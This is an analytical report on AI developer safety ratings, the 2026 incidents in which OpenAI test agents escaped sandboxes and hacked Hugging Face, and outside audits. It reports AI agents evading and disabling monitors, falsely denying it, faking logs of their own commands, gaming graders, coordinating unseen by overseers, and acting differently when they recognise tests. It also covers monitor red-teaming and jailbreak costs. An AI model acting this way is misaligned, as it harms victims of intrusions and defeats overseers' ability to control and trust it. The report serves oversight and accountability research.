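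Public criticism is also a bad way to compare companies, because staff are not equally free to speak. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that stop people raising safety concerns. If its staff complain publicly more than Meta's do, the reason might be that freedom rather than worse conditions. The index reviewers faced the same difficulty with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where they knew of no whistleblowers. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation.

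### Do better grades go with fewer incidents?

The raters do not claim to predict incidents. The Future of Life Institute says in its summary of the index that it wants to make safety practices "visible and comparable" and create pressure on companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues write that improving frameworks could make AI substantially safer, assuming that a better framework reduces risk. They call for research into whether companies follow their written commitments.

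This is a reasonable defence of the ratings, but there is also little evidence that they create pressure. Stelling and colleagues cite four works to support the claim that companies respond to public evaluation, but none is about AI developers. One, evidently cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents. It is also discouraging that several companies weakened the promises in their frameworks while outsiders were grading them.

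Developers could also object that some of the marks depend on opinions rather than precautions. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company can reject that proposal and still run its models carefully. Cohere left the risk of AI acting autonomously out of its framework because it considered the research on the subject immature, and this lowered its framework score. Whether it deserved the lower score depends on whether the risk is real, which Cohere disputes.

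Chinese companies may have a stronger complaint, because they work under binding rules on matters such as security assessments before release and so have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to make the comparison fairer, but still concluded that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than their own efforts.

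Comparing the grades with incidents would be difficult even if everyone accepted the criteria. With nine companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The companies with the highest grades also have some of the most capable and widely used models, so they have more opportunities for failure. If a developer runs ten times as many AI agents as a competitor, and each agent is half as likely to cause an incident, the developer will still have five times as many incidents.

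Another problem with using the index as a predictor is that one of the 2026 edition's new indicators covers serious past incidents and how companies responded to them. A developer with many incidents should therefore get a lower grade, so any match between its grade and its record would partly reflect how the institute built the index.

Highly ranked developers have still been linked to serious incidents. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that top-ranked Anthropic faced questions about whether the US military had used its model in an attack that killed about 120 people at an Iranian school. Agents at second-ranked OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in the month the index appeared.

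The reviewers' comments may be more useful than their grades. They had criticised OpenAI for leaving the period of internal use largely unassessed, which was a more specific warning than a grade of C, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. But the reviewers thought internal use was under-examined across the industry, so their comment did not identify OpenAI as the company most likely to have an accident.

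Raters can test models directly instead of relying on documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company cannot raise its score by writing a better policy, but the index covers only one kind of safeguard and does not measure how the company supervises its own agents.

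Researchers could test whether the broader grades predict serious incidents by taking the July 2026 scores, leaving out the domain that includes past incidents, and comparing them with each company's incidents over the next few years, relative to how much people use its models. Someone other than the developers would have to count the incidents, since some developers look harder for them than others.

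## The AI incidents of 2026 and the claims made before them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had already published several accounts of how it would keep such agents under control, and in August it published a detailed report on the break-in. Outsiders can therefore compare its claims with the events almost day by day, which is impossible for most of the year's other incidents.

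### What OpenAI had claimed

Fifteen months earlier, in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI had warned that a model with strong hacking skills and enough independence might bypass monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments that limit what a model can reach), and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The requirement covered models at the High capability level, one step below Critical, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype used by a small number of employees, and it was being tested at the time.

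OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, was more definite. It states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outbound network traffic) and describes OpenAI's environments as "continuously monitored". Both statements come from the section on protecting models and data from theft, and the document covers internal use only "in some cases". A lawyer could argue that neither statement was a promise about evaluations, but a customer or regulator would probably have read them as one.

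OpenAI published a third document, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July, while the incident was under way. It was released with the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in. OpenAI rated Sol's cyber capability High but below Critical, because in tests Sol found software flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. The card's section on security controls is about adversaries stealing customer data or the model.

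Two of OpenAI's remarks at the launch look better in hindsight. OpenAI disclosed in the card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user had asked for, though it rarely did so. It also cautioned in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

### Four warnings

In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in an internal system. Other agents found it and left their own, and the notes became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. Over the next ten weeks, staff noticed something wrong four times, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

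| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No recorded response before the break-in |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity inside the research network | Traced it to a hacking evaluation and let the evaluation run |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of a shared service | Took the service offline, closed the routes they knew of and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
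| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the evaluations, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The May sighting was the earliest, and it was among the most specific because it showed the same behaviour that led to the break-in about six weeks later. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. At Texas City, too, the people who needed the most precise evidence did not have it.

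On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents in a hacking evaluation were using the message board to move through the network, but on-call staff then advised that nobody had to stop the run. OpenAI gave no reason for this advice in its account of that day. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, so an alert about hacking may have looked like the test working as intended.

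By 5 July the agents had overloaded the shared service until it stopped working. Staff fixed the weaknesses they found and reported a new one to the software's maker. These fixes did not stop the agents from getting back on the internet by 8 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. It went to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It told the public on 21 July.

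OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly about the missed warnings. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, it wrote "should have". The second wording is fairer, because staff had seen agents on the internet without permission in May. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, likewise wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on" the signs.

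### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal work by coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. An OpenAI employee told Booth that evaluations ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the escaped prototype could do. Because OpenAI thought the prototype was less dangerous than it was, it did not run the monitors that could have corrected the mistake. When a developer reports that it has seen no serious misbehaviour, readers need to know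 what it was monitoring.

OpenAI says that the monitors it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company had already used the incident to improve those monitors, so it was testing them on behaviour it had just adjusted them to detect. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

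The claim about production safeguards, the protections on models that customers use, has somewhat better support. In preliminary experiments, models became more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had left these protections off in the evaluations to measure what the models could do without them.

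After the break-in, OpenAI found a further warning in its training records. Agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the prototype. Some had earned rewards by doing so, which would have reinforced the habit. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A developer could track the rate of probing and the number of apparently impossible tasks before an accident. OpenAI would have learned more about this particular failure from these figures than it did from its general risk ratings.

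### Was the rating of Sol wrong?

The break-in does not prove that OpenAI overstated Sol's limits. The prototype led the attack, and one Sol agent repeated a technique that prototype agents had already worked out. Sol might still have been unable to complete such an attack alone.

However, OpenAI had rated models one at a time, and in July hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries. The company wrote afterwards that autonomous agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which sounds much like its definition of Critical. Yet in September, *Path to Astra* called Astra the first model OpenAI was designating Critical. The framework's thresholds describe what a single model can do, with tools if necessary, so they may miss what a group can do.

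A more specific test might have given better warning. After the incident, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test in which a model could go after off-limits systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of trials and Astra in none. The card's statement that GPT-5.6 rarely exceeded a user's intent was based on ordinary coding work, so the 56% does not contradict it, but a reader of the card could hardly have predicted that rate. OpenAI designed the test with hindsight, and Astra's result shows only that it passes this test.

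The card may also misdescribe how ExploitGym was graded. OpenAI wrote in the card that a task counted as solved only if a judge confirmed that the model had exploited the intended flaw. In August, it wrote that its version of the grader did not check this. The two statements may refer to different runs, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy in its reports.

### The pause and the new rules

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

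The cause of the pause is not entirely clear. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and its framework required a halt if a model was rated Critical. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. But in September it said that, after the incident, it had paused for two weeks to strengthen its training systems.

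Whether the pause was predictable depends on its cause. If OpenAI paused because of Astra, its framework worked as written, and an outsider could have predicted the pause from the rule. If it paused because of the break-in, it did more than its published rules required. The framework tied a halt to a model's measured capabilities. If there was evidence that safeguards were failing, OpenAI had promised only to check it and review whether the safeguards were sufficient, so the alert of 27 June did not require it to pause.

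On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. A developer that uses this much extra computing power for monitoring probably believes the risk is real.

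For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the 27 June alert had ranked as severe enough, this rule would have changed the decision, because the responders had established that the activity was real.

In September the monitors in OpenAI's new system caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August OpenAI had described new network controls, designed so that a single compromised workload or service could not by itself open a path to the internet. A configuration error differs somewhat from that scenario, but the controls still failed to keep the model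 offline, although the monitoring worked and staff acted on it.

In November OpenAI said it could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This claim was easier for outsiders to check, because an assessor with access to the system could time the cutoff. The company did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

### Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI's other cases

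Anthropic also disclosed in April that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. It found out when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) links to a report that Anthropic's Claude had breached three companies.

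One of Anthropic's incidents, from April, went unnoticed for about three months, as the letter from Representative Casar's office pointed out. This delay weakens Anthropic's August argument that its models were unlikely to be able to misbehave undetected. The breaches were not catastrophes, so they do not refute Anthropic's judgement, in its February Risk Report, that the catastrophic risk from misalignment was very low.

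*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that an independent testing firm misconfigured its systems, which let a model that Meta was developing reach the internet and hack a third party. Even a perfectly accurate description of Meta's own controls would not have revealed this danger, because the error was the testing firm's. Raters reward outside testing, but in this case it added a point of failure.

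By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

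OpenAI said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published shortly before the Medicare breach, that after an incident it would consider whether the law required a report and whether other outreach was advisable. The framework set no deadline for notifying victims when the law does not require notification. The delay could mean that the company found the breach late or reported it late, and the framework would have given Australia little protection in either case.

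On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The August rules had extended monitoring to much more of the company's work, but they would be less useful if agents could switch the monitors off.

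### The claims beside the events

The table sorts the main cases by whether the earlier claim was false, left out the situation in which something went wrong, or was true while something else failed. Several cases could reasonably go in another category.

| Document and date | Claim | What happened | Did the claim cover it? | Earlier internal warning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | A little-used prototype led the Hugging Face break-in | No | Yes | Silent |
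| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Environments "continuously monitored" | Monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations | On a plain reading | Yes | False, unless it meant only network alarms |
| Same | Sandboxes, with outbound traffic restricted by default | Agents reached the internet | Yes | Yes, that same week | Held as worded, but the sandbox failed |
| Same | Staff assess incidents and consider outreach | Australia heard of the Medicare breach three months later | Only in part | Not known | Silent on deadlines |
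| OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, July 2026 | In tests, Sol could not complete attacks on well-defended targets | Sol joined an attack that another model led | Not the other model, or groups | Yes | Silent |
| Same | Safeguards on the released product are sufficient | The evaluations ran without them | No | Yes | Held, while unprotected tests failed |
| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | Very low catastrophic risk from misalignment | Claude breached three companies during tests | No, the harm was far smaller | Not known | Silent |
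| OpenAI, incident summary, August 2026 | A single compromise cannot by itself open the internet | A configuration error gave a model limited access | Nearly | Yes, from July | False in effect |
| OpenAI, monitoring rules, August 2026 | Monitoring of capable models that use tools | Agents weakened monitoring in two cases | In part | Not known | Held, but agents could interfere |

Only two of the nine claims look false, and both are debatable. A fact-checker who tested every sentence OpenAI published before July would have found few errors but missed the main danger. The scope of the claims was more revealing than their accuracy. OpenAI had named sandbox escape as a serious risk in 2025 but had not clearly required safeguards against it in small-scale research or evaluations. A careful reader of the framework could have noticed that gap before the accident.

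The table has the same weakness as an accident inquiry, because it starts from known failures and works back to the nearest claim. Safety documents also leave out many situations in which nothing goes wrong. The gap in OpenAI's framework stands out because the company had identified the danger, but the table cannot show how often such gaps lead to accidents.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. According to EconoTimes, the state cites at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments, and wants a court order requiring safeguards.

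OpenAI's reports contain evidence for both sides of the state's lawsuit. The state can point to the framework's warning about sandbox escape, the sightings in May and the decision of 27 June. OpenAI had argued in August that it had tested the sandbox, that the agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws, and that the incident arose from a rare combination of events. That defence is stronger for the first escape than for the one in July, because by July staff knew that agents had taken over a shared service. Two days after the state sued, OpenAI published a new account of its safeguards.

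### Why the record yields no correlation

It would be natural to ask next whether developers that made stronger claims had fewer incidents in 2026. There are far too few developers to tell. Suppose that readiness claims predict AI incidents about as well as safety-climate surveys predict injuries, with a correlation of -0.22. The number of organisations needed for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level is approximately:

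n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(0.22))² + 3 = (2.80 / 0.224)² + 3 ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The function artanh converts the correlation to a scale on which its random error depends only on the number of organisations. (The minus sign makes no difference to the sample size.)

Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies with safety frameworks. A study of all twelve would have about a 10% chance of detecting the relation, only slightly above the 5% chance of a false positive if there were no relation. Detecting even a correlation of -0.5 would take about 29 organisations. Twelve would be enough only if the correlation were about -0.73, far stronger than the average in the injury studies.

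Following the same twelve companies for 14 years would give 168 yearly observations, but these would carry less information than observations of 168 separate companies, because a careless developer may well stay careless from one year to the next. The companies' claims would also change during that time, as OpenAI's did within weeks of the break-in.

The incident counts are no more reliable. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, and a month later California alleged at least 80. The two lists probably use different definitions, but a fourfold difference for a single company could easily reverse a ranking of developers. The Hugging Face break-in could be counted as one incident or three, because the agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and used an account at another company.

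Developers that look harder also find more incidents, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its evaluation transcripts. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Hugging Face noticed this incident because it was the victim, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. When an escape harms nobody outside the developer, there is no outside victim to notice it.

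The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in either. Booth reported that the new laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Publishing can also create legal risk. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it released its technical report. If lawsuits mostly follow voluntary disclosures, other developers may publish less, and the most open companies will look the most dangerous. But a court could also penalise concealment, which would encourage developers to disclose more.

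Developers do not all run the same risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of dangerous capabilities, the kind of test that safety frameworks encourage. A developer that never ran such tests could not have had that accident, though it would also know less about its models. A fair comparison between developers would need incident rates, which depend on how many hours each developer's agents had worked with tools, at what stage of development, and with which safeguards switched off.

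## Outside assessment of AI developers and the laws on it

Outsiders need access to a developer's records to count the hours its agents worked or check which monitors were running. In 2026 several developers gave outside assessors more of this access than before. The assessors found weaknesses that the companies had not described in public. But the companies invited the assessors, limited what they could examine, and could usually remove material from what the assessors published.

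OpenAI has written that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation", but developers are more cautious about promising outside assessment in their safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's for those that are "available and feasible".

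### What METR thought possible in May

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

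METR considered means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. It summarised its findings in METR's *Progress Report* (2026):

- **Means:** Agents could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive:** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.
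- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an agent could disable or fool them.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

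In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated for days on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's account of motive fits these agents well, because they were mostly trying to get passing scores on tasks that were often impossible. The definition of a rogue deployment fits them less well, because OpenAI had launched them all. Even so, METR's description of what might go wrong was closer to what happened than OpenAI's ratings of individual models.

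It is much harder to say how good a forecast it was. METR gave no probability in its summary, and it judged what agents could do, which is different from how likely they were to do it. Suppose a reader took "plausibly" to mean a 10% chance of a serious incident at each company that year. If the companies' risks were independent, the chance of at least one incident would be:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

If the reader took it to mean 50%, the chance would be 94%. An incident at OpenAI fits either reading, so it does not show whether METR's confidence was well judged.

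METR reached the same conclusion about all four companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which left out the word "plausibly" in its summary. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An outsider could therefore learn that all four were exposed, but not that OpenAI was more likely than the others to have the next big failure. Ajeya Cotra, who led the assessment with Hjalmar Wijk, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the July attack surprised even her.

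### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the software that monitors its AI agents. He played a misbehaving model and tried to escape detection. Charnock and colleagues call the project the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems.

Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. 80,000 Hours lists overly broad permissions, jobs on cloud computers that no monitor covered, and monitors that were trivial to trick. Readers could not have learned of these weaknesses from Anthropic's published judgement that the overall risk was very low, although that judgement may still have been right.

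METR thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to repeat what Rein did, because they had to reason in writing to plan anything difficult, and monitors could read that reasoning. Nobody monitored Rein's private notes. If the monitors had read them, they would have caught Rein almost immediately.

That reassurance applies only where a monitor is running. METR had found models to be poor at stealth, so Anthropic more likely overlooked the April incident because of a gap in monitoring coverage or review than because of skilful deception.

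### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to study how its agents had behaved. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI published its own technical report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it.

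Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample would make almost every agent look like an attacker. The investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

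The investigators found that agents had learned to falsify records of their own actions. An agent could appear to run one command while it ran another, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more careful fake would have been harder to notice. This is a problem for both employees and outsiders, who rely on these records to find out what an agent did.

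They also helped resolve a discrepancy between OpenAI's August account and its system card. The agents had gone to such lengths because they believed a grader would check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. The investigators understood that OpenAI had not run that check, which supports the August account, at least for these runs.

OpenAI restricted the investigation in several ways:

- It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.
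- The seven agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.
- The investigators could not run the prototype that had supplied about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had withdrawn it from its own researchers too, which was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could test how the model would behave in other situations.
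- They could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any unpublished information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty excerpts of agents' raw reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. Sol's write-ups often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by Sol, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any.

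### Do these terms encourage truthful reports?

Studies of pollution and factory audits suggest several conditions under which auditors are more likely to report what they find. The investigation at OpenAI met some of those conditions.

| Condition | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the assessor | No, OpenAI invited the investigators |
| The company does not control the assessor's pay | Mostly. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models |
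| A third party repeats some of the work | No, and the limits on publishing raw material would make this difficult |
| Pay depends on accuracy | No |
| Assessors know the subject | Yes |
| Visits come as a surprise | No |

METR is in a better position than the auditors in Gujarat, who could lose their fees by reporting bad news. But it can lose access, which it needs for its work and which no law obliged these companies to give. METR acknowledges that this affects its reports. In May it left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. In August the investigators considered that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions in both reports.

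Until a company in the May assessment approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without METR telling anyone. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen four similar companies and had no reason to suspect that there had been others. There is no sign that any company left, but the terms would have kept a withdrawal secret.

Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. In return, the companies gave up the right to approve the final report, which they had under some of METR's earlier agreements. An assessor that needed approval to publish anything would be much less useful to outsiders.

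Outside criticism can also improve a self-assessment. METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, expected the company to change its public risk report, and issued an updated review to cover the changes. Readers can compare the two versions of the review to see what the criticism achieved.

### A good result on a different risk

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, avoided the problem of access by attacking models itself. In July it tested how much it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

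The researchers broke known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) into their basic parts. Software then recombined the parts into a vast range of attacks and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal attack.

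Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every area cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. These figures assume the attacker makes little effort, so an expert might spend less.

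The results roughly agree with the AI Safety Index, which also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above Google DeepMind and xAI. But two unrelated rankings of four companies would have the same top two one time in six.

OpenAI's good result in FAR.AI's test was almost no help in predicting the failure it had the same month. FAR.AI tested whether a person could persuade the released product to do harm, and it warns that its leaderboard is "a floor, not a clean bill of health". In July no person asked Sol to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that block cyber misuse. METR thought those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Sol could therefore be among the best-protected models on the market and still join a break-in during a test run without those filters.

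### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, says its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated this (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 2%. A safer model that oversteps its limits in 5% of real tasks, but recognises only half of the tests, would score 2.5% and look worse. Inside and outside assessors who use the same kind of test will make the same mistake, so their agreement would be little evidence that they are right.

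Recognising a test does not always make a model behave well. The July agents recognised that a grader would score their work and spent days trying to fool it. They were trying to get a good score, and if a grader rewards obedience, trying to score well could make a model look more obedient than it is. OpenAI found that Astra never went after off-limits systems in a test built after the break-in. That result could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

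Assessors can reduce this problem by studying what models do in ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise, but this requires access to a company's internal records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the finished version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

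### Proposals for regular assessment

Researchers have proposed several kinds of regular assessment, which differ mainly in how much an assessor must accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status, according to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice in January 2026, and a suitable minimum |
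| AAL-2 | See more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In its May assessment, METR looked at whole companies, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but still depended a good deal on what the companies chose to tell it. Even a full AAL-2 audit could fail to detect deception by a determined company.

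Several parts of the proposal resemble the changes that worked in Gujarat. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that would make them depend less on the companies. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would gain if demand for audits grew.

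*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower check, in which an independent reviewer examines whether a company follows its own framework. This should make it harder for the company to ignore its promises, and it requires less agreement about what good practice is. But reviews cost money and could expose the company's secrets or damage its reputation. Their main weakness is that a reviewer can only hold a company to what it wrote. A reviewer in June could have found OpenAI fully compliant while agents were using the message board in tests that its framework did not clearly cover.

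An embedded assessment could look beyond the framework. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, recommend roughly the following procedure:

1. The developer and the evaluators agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection.
2. Evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work. If the developer refuses a request, it has to give a reason.
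3. They examine whether monitors cover all important activity and whether staff act on the alerts, whether agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models deceive or cheat at any stage from training onwards.
4. They work continuously, and investigate separately after a serious incident.
5. They publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer may remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators state whether the removals matter.
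6. A senior employee takes formal responsibility for the response, and the developer publishes which recommendations it will follow.
7. Serious unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body and, as the system matures, to the government if nobody else deals with them.

Inspectors already work on site in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. Developers have reason to worry that evaluators will see trade secrets or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and assessments take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues propose limiting what evaluators can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor.

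The third step would probably have revealed before July that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its evaluations. But it might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had already failed to act on what its own staff saw in May. The steps on responsibility and escalation mattered at least as much as access for this failure.

### What developers have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators even if others did not follow. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outsiders "employee level" access. Both companies have also cited their pledges under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

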